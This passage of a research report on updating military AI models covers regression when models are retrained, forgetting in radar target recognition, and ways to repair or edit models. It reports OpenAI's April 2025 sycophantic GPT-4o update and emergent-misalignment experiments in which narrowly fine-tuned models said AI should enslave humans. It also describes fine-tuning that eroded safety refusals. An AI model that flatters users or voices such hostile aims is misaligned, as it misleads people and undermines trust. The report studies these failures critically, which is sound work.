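| Old model right | 8,700 | 300 | 9,000 |
| Old model wrong | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The negative flip rate is 3 percent (300 images broken) and the positive flip rate is 5 percent (500 fixed), so accuracy rises by 2 percentage points. The same rise could have come with no broken images, or with as many as 800 if all the new model's errors were new. A paired significance test can show whether the difference between 500 fixed and 300 broken is larger than chance would explain, but not whether the 300 new errors are harmless.

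One way to judge the 300 is to ask what would happen if the two models' errors were independent. The new model would then fail on 8 percent of the 9,000 images that the old one got right, which is 720. It would also fix 92 percent of the other 1,000, which is 920, and accuracy would again rise by 200 images. Real models break fewer because they learn from much the same data and find the same pictures hard. Yan and colleagues divide the actual rate by the rate under independence to get a relative negative flip rate:

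relative NFR = NFR ÷ [(1 − old error rate) × new error rate] = 0.03 ÷ (0.90 × 0.08) ≈ 0.42.

Published rates are not always comparable, because researchers divide by different totals. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides the number of new errors by the number of cases the old model got right, which here gives 300 ÷ 9,000, or 3.3 percent. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) also measured how many of the new model's errors the old one had made too. In this example, the old model had made 500 of the new model's 800 errors, so the other 300, more than a third, would be new to operators who had learnt the old model's weaknesses.

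Flips can also go unnoticed when the error total in a row of results does not change. In the invented test on 1,000 vehicles, the old and new models each made 19 errors on armoured vehicles. If the two models were wrong about entirely different vehicles, the update broke 19 correct answers and fixed 19 wrong ones.

### What the experiments found

Srivastava and colleagues showed that flips don't require a large network or new data. They trained pairs of simple credit-risk models on identical data, changing only the random choices. Both models in a pair were right about 70.5 percent of the time, but one erred on 5.5 percent of the cases that the other got right, including some on which a model had been confident. Different pairs also disagreed about different cases. As the researchers compared more pairs, the number of cases that had flipped at least once levelled off at about 800, or 40.5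 percent of the test set. The new errors found after one retraining therefore poorly predict which errors the next will introduce.

Language models behave the same way. Xie and colleagues adapted BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to several standard tasks and repeated the adaptation with different random choices. In four of the tasks, average accuracy moved by less than one percentage point, but 2.3 to 4.2 percent of cases went from right to wrong.

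Adding good data raises accuracy but doesn't stop the flips. When Yan and colleagues doubled the number of training pictures per category, the error rate on ImageNet fell from 28.6 to 23.7 percent, but 4.0 percent of the test pictures still went from right to wrong. By the formula above, about 8.9 percent went from wrong to right, so the update introduced nearly one new error for every two it corrected.

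Badly labelled data can do much more damage without lowering average accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues trained a model to read single characters on a small, clean set of pictures. They then retrained it on a set five times as large, in which they swapped a quarter of the labels between lookalikes such as the letter "o" and the digit "0". Overall accuracy rose from 64 to 77 percent, but accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89 to 10 percent. Accuracy on the capital letter Z fell from 79 to 21 percent, although they had not changed its labels. People who label combat footage in a hurry are also likely to confuse vehicles that look alike, so their mistakes would be concentrated in a few kinds of vehicle.

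Checking accuracy for each category would have caught the damage to 0 and Z, but it can miss damage to a group that is not one of the categories. In another experiment, Srivastava and colleagues trained a model to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and corrupted the labels on reviews of comedies. At some levels of corruption, accuracy rose for both positive and negative reviews but fell for reviews of comedies. Similarly, the drone's model might get worse at identifying vehicles filmed at dusk, which a table of results by vehicle type would not show.

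In these image experiments, updates that add categories cause the most new errors. Yan and colleagues trained a model on 500 of the ImageNet categories and its replacement on all 1,000. Of the pictures from the original 500 categories, 8.05 percent went from right to wrong. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) reports 9.15 percent in a similar test and attributes the errors to smaller margins. A model gives each category a score and picks the highest, and the margin is the right category's lead over its closest rival. Every added category is another possible rival, so margins shrink and some disappear. In a small demonstration, adding dogs made the model worse at recognising cats. An army that teaches its drone to recognise a new type of armoured vehicle therefore has good reason to retest it on the types it already knew, especially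 those that look similar to the new one.

A model with a better architecture makes fewer errors overall but still gets some inputs wrong that the old model got right. Yan and colleagues simulated a switch from AlexNet, a landmark 2012 network, to the much more accurate ResNet-152, and 3 percent of the pictures went from right to wrong. Xie and colleagues moved from BERT to its larger version on a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy rose by 0.35 percentage points, but the negative flip rate, the share of answers that went from right to wrong, was 2.82 percent, about eight times the gain in accuracy.

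Flips also tend to cluster. Xie and colleagues used templates to generate 500 sentence pairs for each of several language skills. In one test of active and passive sentences, the old model almost never failed, while the larger one failed 90 percent of the time. Models tended to pass or fail nearly all the cases in a test, so a low overall flip rate can hide the loss of an entire skill, just as the retrained drone's better average hid its errors on buses.

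Later experiments found the same pattern in newer language models. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, adapted Meta's Llama 1 and its successor, Llama 2, to the same tasks by the same procedure. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a description, accuracy rose from 72.74 percent with Llama 1 to 72.91 percent with Llama 2. But 10.27 percent of the answers went from right to wrong, and 10.44 percent went from wrong to right. On school mathematics, Llama 2 was more accurate by nearly nine percentage points, yet 8.49 percent of the answers still went from right to wrong. Echterhoff and colleagues generally found more such flips where the gain in accuracy was small.

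In August 2026, Sheng and Lu published more recent evidence from updates to the open-weight models Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On a set of programming exercises, the older models solved between 43 and 125 problems, depending on the update, and their successors failed 10 to 17 of those. These models are small by current standards, and Sheng and Lu switched off Qwen3's step-by-step reasoning. Updates to the strongest current models probably introduce failures on a smaller share of such easy exercises, because those models fail few of them overall.

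A language model for staff work may also depend on a separate search component to find documents for it to read. *RAGFlip* (2026) applies the same method to the search component, counting the queries whose results get worse when a separately trained component replaces the existing one.

### Ways to break less, and what they cost

Researchers have tried to make the new model keep the old one's correct answers. The simplest method is to change the loss so that an error counts for more if the old model got the case right:

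total loss = ordinary loss + λ × ordinary loss on cases the old model got right.

With λ set to 1, an error on a case the old model got right counts double. The method pushes the new model harder to get these cases right but gives it no information about how the old model did so.

Distillation supplies some of that information. During training, the engineers run each picture through the old model as well and penalise the new one for producing different scores. The old model might score a picture 0.7 for "tractor", 0.2 for "armoured vehicle" and 0.1 for "bus", and the new model has to come close to all three numbers. Ordinary distillation treats the old model's right and wrong answers alike. Yan and colleagues therefore introduced focal distillation, which multiplies the penalty for each picture by

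α + β × 1[old answer right].

With α and β at their usual values of 1 and 5, a picture the old model got right counts six times as much as one it got wrong.

An ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose scores the system averages. Averaging cancels many of the accidental differences between training runs, so two ensembles disagree less than two single models. The table shows how these methods performed when Yan and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, twice on the same ImageNet pictures. The old model's error rate was 30.24 percent in every row except the last, where the old system was also an ensemble and the rate was 26.07 percent.

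| Method | New error rate | Negative flip rate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 30.29% | 6.44% | None |
| Weighted loss | 29.34% | 5.72% | Tuning λ |
| Ordinary distillation | 31.12% | 3.90% | Running the old model during training |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% | The same, plus tuning α and β |
| Ensembles of 16 models | 25.98% | 1.70% | About 16 times the computing, in training and in use |

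Weighting the loss helped a little here but failed on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal pictures, where it raised the flip rate from 7.77 to 11.07 percent and the error rate from 41.1 to 45.5 percent. Yan and colleagues found it hard to choose a weight large enough to have an effect without leading the model to memorise its training pictures. Focal distillation also needs tuning. When β was raised from 5 to 20, it produced more flips than using no remedy, and the error rate rose to 33.55 percent.

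The table shows that focal distillation removed nearly two-thirds of the new errors and lowered accuracy by 0.18 percentage points. According to the accuracy formula, it also removed two-thirds of the corrections, reducing the positive flip rate from 6.39 percent without a remedy to 2.12 percent. The new model stayed much closer to the old one. That hardly mattered in this experiment, because the two models were equally good and there was nothing to gain from the update.

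This trade-off matters more when the new model is better. Yan and colleagues also replaced ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50. For every 10,000 pictures, focal distillation avoided 197 new errors but lost 265 corrections. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which pictures are affected, just as six bus errors could outweigh 72 corrected tractors.

Ensembles also make fewer corrections, but unlike focal distillation they reduce flips without raising the error rate. A small drone, however, may not have the power or computing capacity to run 16 models on every frame. Xie and colleagues found an alternative that needs extra computation only during training. They trained 20 candidates, measured how often each one got wrong what the others got right, and kept the single model that did so least. On a test of whether two sentences have the same meaning, that model had an average flip rate of 2.79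 percent, against 4.30 percent for a randomly chosen model, and its accuracy was slightly higher. An army that can retrain in days could choose among several candidates in this way if it had the computing power to train them.

Another approach is to blend the old and new models after training. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, compute each weight of the final model as

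final weight = α × old weight + (1 − α) × new weight.

This α is unrelated to the one in focal distillation. Setting α to 1 gives the old model and setting it to 0 gives the new one. The engineers can try values in between without retraining.

The method works only if the new model began its training from the old model's weights. Two models that start separately can do the same job with differently arranged weights, and a model halfway between them may do it badly. Schumann and colleagues found that a model trained from a generic starting point ended up three times as far from the old model as one trained from the old weights, with a region of high loss between it and the old model.

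They tested the method on text classifiers after adding training data. Compared with training afresh, blending cut negative flips for a virtual assistant from 3.3 to 1.4 percent with no loss of accuracy. For banking questions, it cut them from 3.0 to 0.8 percent, but accuracy fell from 86.2 to 85.5 percent. Blending did not help when the update added a category to a news classifier, where the negative flip rate was 3.6 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for fresh training.

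In November 2025, Ricci and colleagues published margin-preserving training, a method designed for updates that add categories. During training, they add a fixed bonus to the new categories' scores, so an old category has to outscore a new one by more than the bonus to win. They remove the bonus when the model goes into use, and the old categories keep most of their lead. The bonus alone weakens the model's performance on the new categories, so Ricci and colleagues combine it with focal distillation from both the old model and a separate new model trained in the ordinary way on all the categories.

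On ImageNet, this reduced flips from 9.15 to 6.09 percent with practically no change in overall accuracy. Even this best result left about two-thirds of the flips. Focal distillation from the old model alone only reduced flips to between 7.55 and 8.09 percent in the same test, a much smaller benefit than in Yan and colleagues' experiment with unchanged categories. To get the larger reduction, engineers have to train an additional model and tune a bonus for each dataset.

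### Keeping old answers can keep old errors

Keeping a new model close to an old one can also carry over the old model's faults. If the drone's old model marks some tractors as armoured vehicles, distilling from it pushes the new model towards the error that the army is retraining it to remove. Focal distillation reduces this effect but does not eliminate it, because α still applies to pictures the old model got wrong. When Yan and colleagues set α to zero, the flip rate more than doubled, from 2.35 to 5.25 percent. They interpret this to mean that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour on all the pictures to reproduce its successes. Engineers could exempt pictures of tractors from the penalty, but only because they already know about that fault.

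A correct old answer can become wrong, for example if the enemy starts mounting guns on tractors. A loss that rewards agreement with last year's labels would then make the new model slower to adapt. Before using any of these methods, an army would have to remove the old test cases whose right answer has changed.

Echterhoff and colleagues argue that if a new language model cannot be right, it should at least make the mistakes users already know how to handle. They train a small set of additional weights, called a compatibility adapter, on top of the new model. When the adapted model's prediction is wrong during training, they push its output towards the old model's, even if the old model was also wrong. This is reasonable for an office assistant but riskier for a weapon, because an enemy may have learnt those mistakes too.

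The adapter's results depended heavily on the quality of the old model. In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, which were about equally good at HellaSwag, the adapter reduced flips from 10.27 to 6.10 percent and raised accuracy to 79.5 percent, perhaps because it combined what both models had learnt. But when the old model was Microsoft's Phi 1, which solved only 3.4 percent of the school mathematics problems, the adapter lowered the new model's accuracy from 30.0 to 27.0 percent and prevented almost no flips. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that the adapter could pass on the old model's biases, but they did not test whether it does.

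A unit could instead run both models and use the old one's answer when the new one seems likely to have got worse. This preserves the new model's corrections, but it roughly doubles the computing and requires a way to spot the risky cases. Sheng and Lu tested several signals, such as the new model's confidence and how far its scores had moved from the old model's. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics, while comparing the two models helped more often on harder mathematics and programming. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining them rarely helped. A unit would have to test the signals on cases with known answers to find which one suits each new model.

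The flip rate is also useful for updates that make a model more cautious. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lets a finished model decline to answer questions about a picture, and sets the threshold for declining according to how many correct answers would be lost. A target-recognition model updated to report "unsure" would need the same check, because declining to name a tank it used to recognise is also a regression.

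### Losing resistance to hostile inputs

All of these counts use ordinary pictures, but an enemy will try to deceive the model. An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) define a robustness negative flip as a case where an attack fails against the old model but succeeds against the new one. They run a separate attack against each model and limit how much the attack may change the picture.

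Angioni and colleagues compared seven image classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist such attacks. When a more resistant model replaced a less resistant one, roughly 2 to 6 percent of the test pictures lost their protection. In one update, the failure rate under attack fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 41.55 to 40.65 percent, because 7.2 percent of the pictures gained protection while 6.3 percent lost it.

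Focal distillation made the model much less resistant to attack. In one update, the failure rate under attack rose from 40.7 to 84.1 percent, and robustness flips rose from 5.3 to 40.4 percent. The retraining had used only unaltered pictures, so it did not train the model to keep its resistance. A test on ordinary footage would have shown only a large improvement, because ordinary errors fell from 12.9 to 5.4 percent and ordinary negative flips from 3.3 to 1.1 percent.

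Angioni and colleagues' own method also trains on attacked pictures, and it pulls the new model towards the old one wherever the old one withstood the attack. Compared with simply installing the new model, it reduced ordinary flips by an average of 1.0 percentage point across ten updates, but reduced robustness flips by only 0.18 points. It avoided the damage that focal distillation did, but it did not solve the original problem.

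Their percentages do not apply to the battlefield. The attacks changed individual pixels in tiny pictures, with full knowledge of the model, whereas an enemy on the ground has paint, nets and decoys and usually has to guess how the model works. But the enemy also has an advantage missing from the experiment. It can retry old tricks after every update and needs only one that now works. A unit that keeps its recordings of past decoys and camouflage could test each new model on them before using it.

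### From laboratory rates to fielded models

None of these experiments tested a fielded military model, whose rates could be higher or lower. In the experiments closest to target recognition, the model classifies a picture that shows one main object. A drone's software must also find the object, so a vehicle it no longer detects would also count as a negative flip. But a drone films the same vehicle in many frames, and one wrong frame may do no harm if the software combines several before raising an alert. A flip rate per vehicle would therefore be more informative than one per frame.

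Accuracy figures alone cannot show how many new mistakes retraining introduces. Suppose Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for recognising objects in drone and satellite imagery, reported that retraining had raised a model's accuracy from 60 to 70 percent. The negative flip rate, the share of all cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, could be anywhere from zero to 30 percent. To narrow that range, the programme would have to compare the two versions case by case on the same labelled footage. A fair comparison of their accuracy already requires that footage, so calculating the flip rate would take little extra work.

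## Correcting one behaviour of a trained model

Armed forces often want to change one thing about a model and leave the rest alone. They may need a drone to recognise one new vehicle, or a language model to stop one unwanted behaviour. Engineers usually do this by fine-tuning, which continues training from weights that already work. Fine-tuning can still damage abilities that have no obvious connection to the correction. Most of the public evidence comes from laboratory tests on radar images of military vehicles and from commercial language models.

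### Why a correction spreads

Each training step uses the gradient of the loss, a list of numbers showing how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. The step moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If the step is meant to improve task A, its effect on task B is roughly

change in loss on B ≈ −η × (gradient for A · gradient for B).

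The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. If the sum is positive, B improves along with A. If it is zero, B hardly changes, and if it is negative, B gets worse.

Suppose the drone's model had only two weights and calculated its score for "armoured vehicle" as

score = w₁ × hull + w₂ × tracks.

"Hull" measures how much the object looks like a metal box, and "tracks" measures whether it runs on tracks. A wheeled tractor has a hull value of 1 and a tracks value of 0, and an armoured vehicle has 1 for both. With weights of 0.70 for hull and 0.20 for tracks, the tractor scores 0.70 and the armoured vehicle 0.90, so both exceed the threshold of 0.6 and set off an alert.

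The correct scores are 0 for the tractor and 1 for the armoured vehicle. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is (0.7, 0) for the tractor and (−0.1, −0.1) for the armoured vehicle. The dot product of these gradients is −0.07, so a gradient step that improves the tractor's score must worsen the armoured vehicle's. The table shows one step with η = 0.5.

| Training step | Weights (hull, tracks) | Tractor's score | Armoured vehicle's score | Result |
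|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 | False alarm on the tractor |
| Tractor only | 0.35, 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.55 | Tractor corrected, armoured vehicle missed |
| Both vehicles | 0.40, 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.65 | Both correct |

Training on the tractor alone lowers the model's weight for the hull, which the model also uses to detect the armoured vehicle. The loss on the armoured vehicle rises by 0.096, well above the 0.035 the formula predicts, because the formula is accurate only for very small steps. Training on both vehicles keeps the model from missing the armoured vehicle, but its score still drops from 0.90 to 0.65, so a smaller change could then push it below the threshold.

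A real network has millions of weights, and most of them affect many answers. Engineers can calculate the product for any two pictures they have, but not when one is missing, for example because somebody has deleted the footage from which the model learnt to recognise a vehicle.

### Forgetting old vehicles while learning new ones

Forgetting is the loss of an earlier skill when a model is trained on something new. Researchers have measured it in models that recognise military vehicles, using MSTAR, a public collection of images of ten types of ground vehicle, including Soviet-designed tanks, armoured personnel carriers and a truck. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud. A vehicle can look very different when imaged from a different side, so two types are easy to confuse.

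In *Multi-Center Prototype Feature Distribution Reconstruction for Class-Incremental SAR Target Recognition*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on four of the vehicles and then added the other six. They compared several methods of adding vehicles and measured how much accuracy each lost on the original four. Some of the methods use replay, which mixes stored examples of the old vehicles into the new training data, as in the last row of the table above.

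| Method | What it keeps from earlier training | Points lost, six updates of one vehicle | Points lost, two updates of three vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without Forgetting (LwF) | The old model, but no images | 64.2 | 46.3 |
| iCaRL | A sample of old images | 36.4 | 26.1 |
| SimpleCIL | One average per vehicle, with the network frozen | 24.7 | 17.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | Ten summaries per vehicle, with the network frozen | 19.8 | 14.9 |

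Learning without Forgetting (LwF) uses distillation from the old model, but only on pictures of the new vehicle, and it lost most of its accuracy on the original four vehicles. A method that replays old images lost 28 points less, though the two methods differ in other ways too. Every method lost less accuracy when the vehicles arrived in two large updates than in six small ones, so an army that adds each new vehicle as soon as it appears may lose more accuracy on older vehicles than one that adds several at once.

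The last two methods freeze the part of the network that turns an image into a list of features and change only the final step, which assigns a label. Zhang and colleagues store ten typical feature lists for each old vehicle and generate artificial examples around them. Unlike the other methods, theirs used additional radar data about the strongest reflections, so the storage technique alone doesn't explain its lead.

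*Distribution Modeling and GenAI-Assisted Projection for SAR Incremental Learning* (Huang, Gao and Akbari, 2025) tests replay more cleanly, because it added stored images to an otherwise unchanged system. The system learnt the ten vehicles two at a time, and practised on artificial images it generated of the earlier ones. It ended with 69.6 percent accuracy over all ten. Storing 200 real images raised that to 79.7 percent, and further improvements raised it to 91.1 percent. Training on all the images at once gave 97.1 percent.

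The ten-vehicle version of MSTAR has fewer than 3,000 training images, so training on everything takes little compute. An army with a collection that size would mainly struggle to keep the images and the right to use them. British firms that train inside Ukraine's protected system, for example, may not have the old images when the next vehicle appears.

A model can, however, learn new vehicles with little forgetting. *IncSAR* (2024) combines two networks, freezes both after training on the first four vehicles, and stores a summary of each vehicle. Accuracy went from 100 percent on four vehicles to 99.2 percent on all ten, or about 19 errors in 2,425 test images. Even if all 19 errors were on the original four vehicles, which account for 938 of the images, accuracy on those four would have fallen by only about two points.

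This result is hard to reconcile with the losses of 20 points or more that Zhang and colleagues found. The experimental setup clearly matters, since the iCaRL method averaged 77.3 percent over the successive stages in Zhang and colleagues' tests but 65.9 percent in those for *IncSAR*, although both started with four vehicles and added six more one at a time. MSTAR is also an easy test. Each image shows one vehicle in the centre, and the radar looked down at nearly the same angle for the training images (17 degrees) and the test images (15 degrees). A frozen network can learn a new vehicle only if its existing features can distinguish it, and they may be less able to do so when the vehicle is half-hidden in a different landscape.

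Militaries are also likely to have very few pictures of new enemy vehicles. Karantaidis, Pantsios and colleagues (2025) gave their models only five images of each added vehicle in *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning For Efficient SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, part of a project financed by the European Defence Fund. Accuracy over all the vehicles learnt so far fell from 99.5 to 52.1 percent with iCaRL, and from 94.5 to 83.6 percent with their own method. These falls reflect both forgetting of earlier vehicles and failure to learn the new ones.

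Methods that learn new classes well can also lose the most accuracy on old ones. *Continual Radar Intra-Pulse Modulation Recognition via Multiview Replay and Class-Balanced Classifier Fine-Tuning*, published in August 2026, compared seven ways of teaching a classifier new types of radar signal, all of which replayed old examples. The method that did best on the newest signals did worse than the paper's proposed method on the old ones and overall. The signals were simulated, but a military unit would face the same choice. A commander who wants a new vehicle recognised at once may judge the update by its accuracy on that vehicle, which would not show how much accuracy was lost on the old ones.

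### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Changes in a language model's behaviour can be harder to measure than forgetting in a classifier, which shows up in a table of accuracy by vehicle. OpenAI found this with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which some 500 million people were using every week. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

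OpenAI wrote in the first of its two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that the update was meant to make the model's default personality "more intuitive and effective", and that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback. The update was therefore more an attempted improvement than the repair of a known fault, but engineers use the same kind of training to correct faults in a model's behaviour.

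The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes that training. The model writes several responses to a request, and reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined changes, including some intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

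Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI also saw cases in which the model's memory of a user increased sycophancy, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

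An invented example shows how two changes that are harmless on their own can combine in this way. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6. Including user ratings would add 0.12 to the candid answer and 0.27 to the flattering one, so the candid answer would still score higher, by 0.92 to 0.87. A second change, made without the first, would add 0.1 to the flattering answer only, and the candid answer would still lead by 0.8 to 0.7. With both changes, the flattering answer would lead by 0.97 to 0.92, a problem that testing each change separately would have missed.

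OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. Its automatic evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and other areas, generally looked good. A small group of users tried the model in a comparison with the existing one and seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could stop a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.

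Expert testers also talked to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began returning to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

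OpenAI has since promised to treat faults in behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions, and to add tests for sycophancy. Both accounts come from the company responsible, and neither gives a rate of sycophantic answers before and after the update. They are still useful because OpenAI admits a mistake in them and describes the tests that missed it. Military staff use commercial models of the same kind, and a model that praises a weak plan would be especially harmful in a headquarters, where officers may consult it to find the plan's weaknesses. The lesson applies less directly to target recognition, where nobody rewards the model for pleasing its operator.

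### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

OpenAI's update changed several things at once, but experiments with a single, narrow change have produced wider effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and did not warn the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

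Models fine-tuned on secure code did not behave this way, nor did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for a security class. Faulty code alone was therefore not enough to cause the behaviour, and the apparent intention to deceive seems to have mattered. One explanation is that training a model to be deceptive about code changes weights that also produce bad behaviour elsewhere.

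The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the questions. Betley and colleagues found a rate of about 6 percent on a wider set of questions they had fixed in advance. A later version, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported rates of up to 50 percent. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), Edward Turner and colleagues replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. They found misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time and produced the effect in a model with only half a billion weights.

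The damage can also be easy to reverse. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also from June 2025, that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour. But engineers would need to notice the problem first, and they would not find it by testing the model only on programming.

These experiments used deliberately harmful training data. An army correcting a staff model would presumably use good examples, but those can have side effects too. In an October 2023 paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on Alpaca, an ordinary public set of instructions and answers. Afterwards, the model gave harmful responses to 16.1 percent of harmful requests, up from 0.3 percent. Llama 2 is an old model, and developers have since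 improved their safety training, so the figure is better evidence that the effect exists than of its current size.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, March 2026) reported that removing refusals from one military language model raised its answer rate by 66.5 percentage points and reduced its performance on other military tasks by an average of only 2 percent.

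### Can engineers confine a repair?

If corrections spread because tasks share weights, engineers could allow only changes that don't affect other tasks. In the two-weight example, they could preserve the armoured vehicle's score by raising the tracks weight by as much as they lower the hull weight. Lowering the hull weight from 0.70 to 0.35 and raising the tracks weight from 0.20 to 0.55 reduces the tractor's score to 0.35 and keeps the armoured vehicle's at 0.90.

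But suppose an excavator drives past, with a hull value of 0.2 and a tracks value of 1. The repair raises its score from 0.34 to 0.62, which sets off a new false alarm. The protection works perfectly for the vehicle the engineers chose, but it does not cover the excavator.

Model editing applies this idea to large language models. It usually replaces one fact, such as who holds an office, by changing selected weights directly instead of training on many examples. ROME, a method Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats part of one layer as a table that links patterns to information. It calculates the weight change that links one pattern to new information while disturbing the other links as little as possible on average.

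Small disturbances from individual edits can add up. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Akshat Gupta and colleagues made successive edits to models with ROME and a related method. The models gradually lost earlier edits and other abilities, and then a single edit could make them collapse. The computing power an edit needs is therefore a poor guide to its effects. Afdideh and colleagues cite a similar objection to the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI, which use computing power as one measure of a modification's importance. Edits that need little computing power but change behaviour substantially could be missed.

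Junfeng Fang and colleagues published AlphaEdit in October 2024. It limits each edit to weight changes that have almost no effect on a protected set of facts, much as the second repair protected the armoured vehicle. In tests of 2,000 successive edits on models of up to eight billion weights, it preserved general abilities much better than earlier methods. The mathematical protection covers only the edited layers' responses to the protected facts, and a behaviour such as flattery is harder to list than a fact.

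Another approach is to freeze the model and train a small module that modifies its calculations. This kind of fix is easy to undo, because removing the module restores the old model exactly. While the module is attached, though, it can affect any answer. Turner and colleagues produced broad misbehaviour with a single module of the smallest possible kind, which changes a weight matrix in just one direction. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Dan Biderman and colleagues taught Llama 2 programming and mathematics, and found that small added modules preserved its old skills better than ordinary fine-tuning but usually taught the new skills less well.

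Add-on modules have also worked in radar recognition without any stored images. In *Residual Subspace Prototype Constraint for SAR Target Class-Incremental Recognition* (2025), Xu, Sun and colleagues trained one module for each new group of vehicles. Accuracy averaged 95.2 percent across the training stages on MSTAR, but only 58.7 percent on SAR-ACD, a harder dataset. Because the input doesn't indicate which module applies, the classifier has to compare each image with old and new classes together, and it can still mistake an old vehicle for a new one.

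Engineers can instead put the correction outside the network and limit when it applies. *P-SER* (Wang, Zhao and Wang, November 2026), a study of ship recognition, addresses groups of radar reflectors that can produce echoes like a ship's. When the network has low confidence in whether it has detected a ship or reflectors, a separate check examines the physical pattern of the strongest echoes and may change the answer. The check does not change high-confidence answers, so its side effects are limited to doubtful cases, but it cannot correct reflectors that the network classifies as a ship with high confidence.

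The strongest guarantees come from provable repair, which uses mathematics to show that a changed network gives the required answers. A network normally chooses which linear formula applies to an input and calculates the result at the same time. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur separate these two steps. Holding the choice of formula constant turns the repair of one layer into a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers can solve exactly. Solving it gives either the smallest change to that layer that meets the requirements or a proof that no change to that layer can meet them.

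Feisi Fu and Wenchao Li proposed a different method in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2022). Many networks divide their possible inputs into small regions and apply one linear formula in each. Fu and Li add a patch that corrects the network's behaviour in the region containing the input it got wrong. In 2023, Zhe Tao and colleagues published a third method, APRNN, which can repair several layers by changing only their weights, so the network keeps its original structure.

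| Method | What the guarantee covers | What it leaves open | Where researchers have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Edited layers respond almost as before to protected facts | Other facts and behaviours | Language models of up to eight billion weights |
| Removable module | Removing it restores the old model | All answers while it is attached | Language models and radar classifiers |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair | Required answers on listed inputs, or throughout specified regions | Side effects on all other inputs | Collision avoidance, handwritten digits and a small ImageNet classifier |
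| Fu and Li's patch | Correct answer in the faulty region, and no change away from it | The same fault in other regions | Similar tasks, with small networks or parts of larger ones |
| APRNN | Required answers throughout specified regions | Side effects on all other inputs | The same three kinds of task |

The collision-avoidance networks are the most promising parallel to military software. They advise an aircraft which way to turn from five numbers, including the other aircraft's distance and speed. Engineers can write a rule such as "if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, do not order a sharp turn" and have a computer prove that the repaired network obeys it for every combination of numbers in a given range. The same method might work for software that steers a drone from a few sensor readings.

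A camera image consists of many thousands of numbers, and nobody can specify which combinations of them show a tractor. Engineers could guarantee the right answer for 200 particular pictures of tractors, and perhaps for blends of those pictures. But the drone will encounter tractors that nobody has photographed, so the repair is useful only if it also works on other pictures. Fu and Li's patch may not correct the same tractor seen from another angle. The other two methods can correct a wider range of pictures, but engineers then have no proof that the repair won't also change the model's answer for an armoured vehicle with a similar outline.

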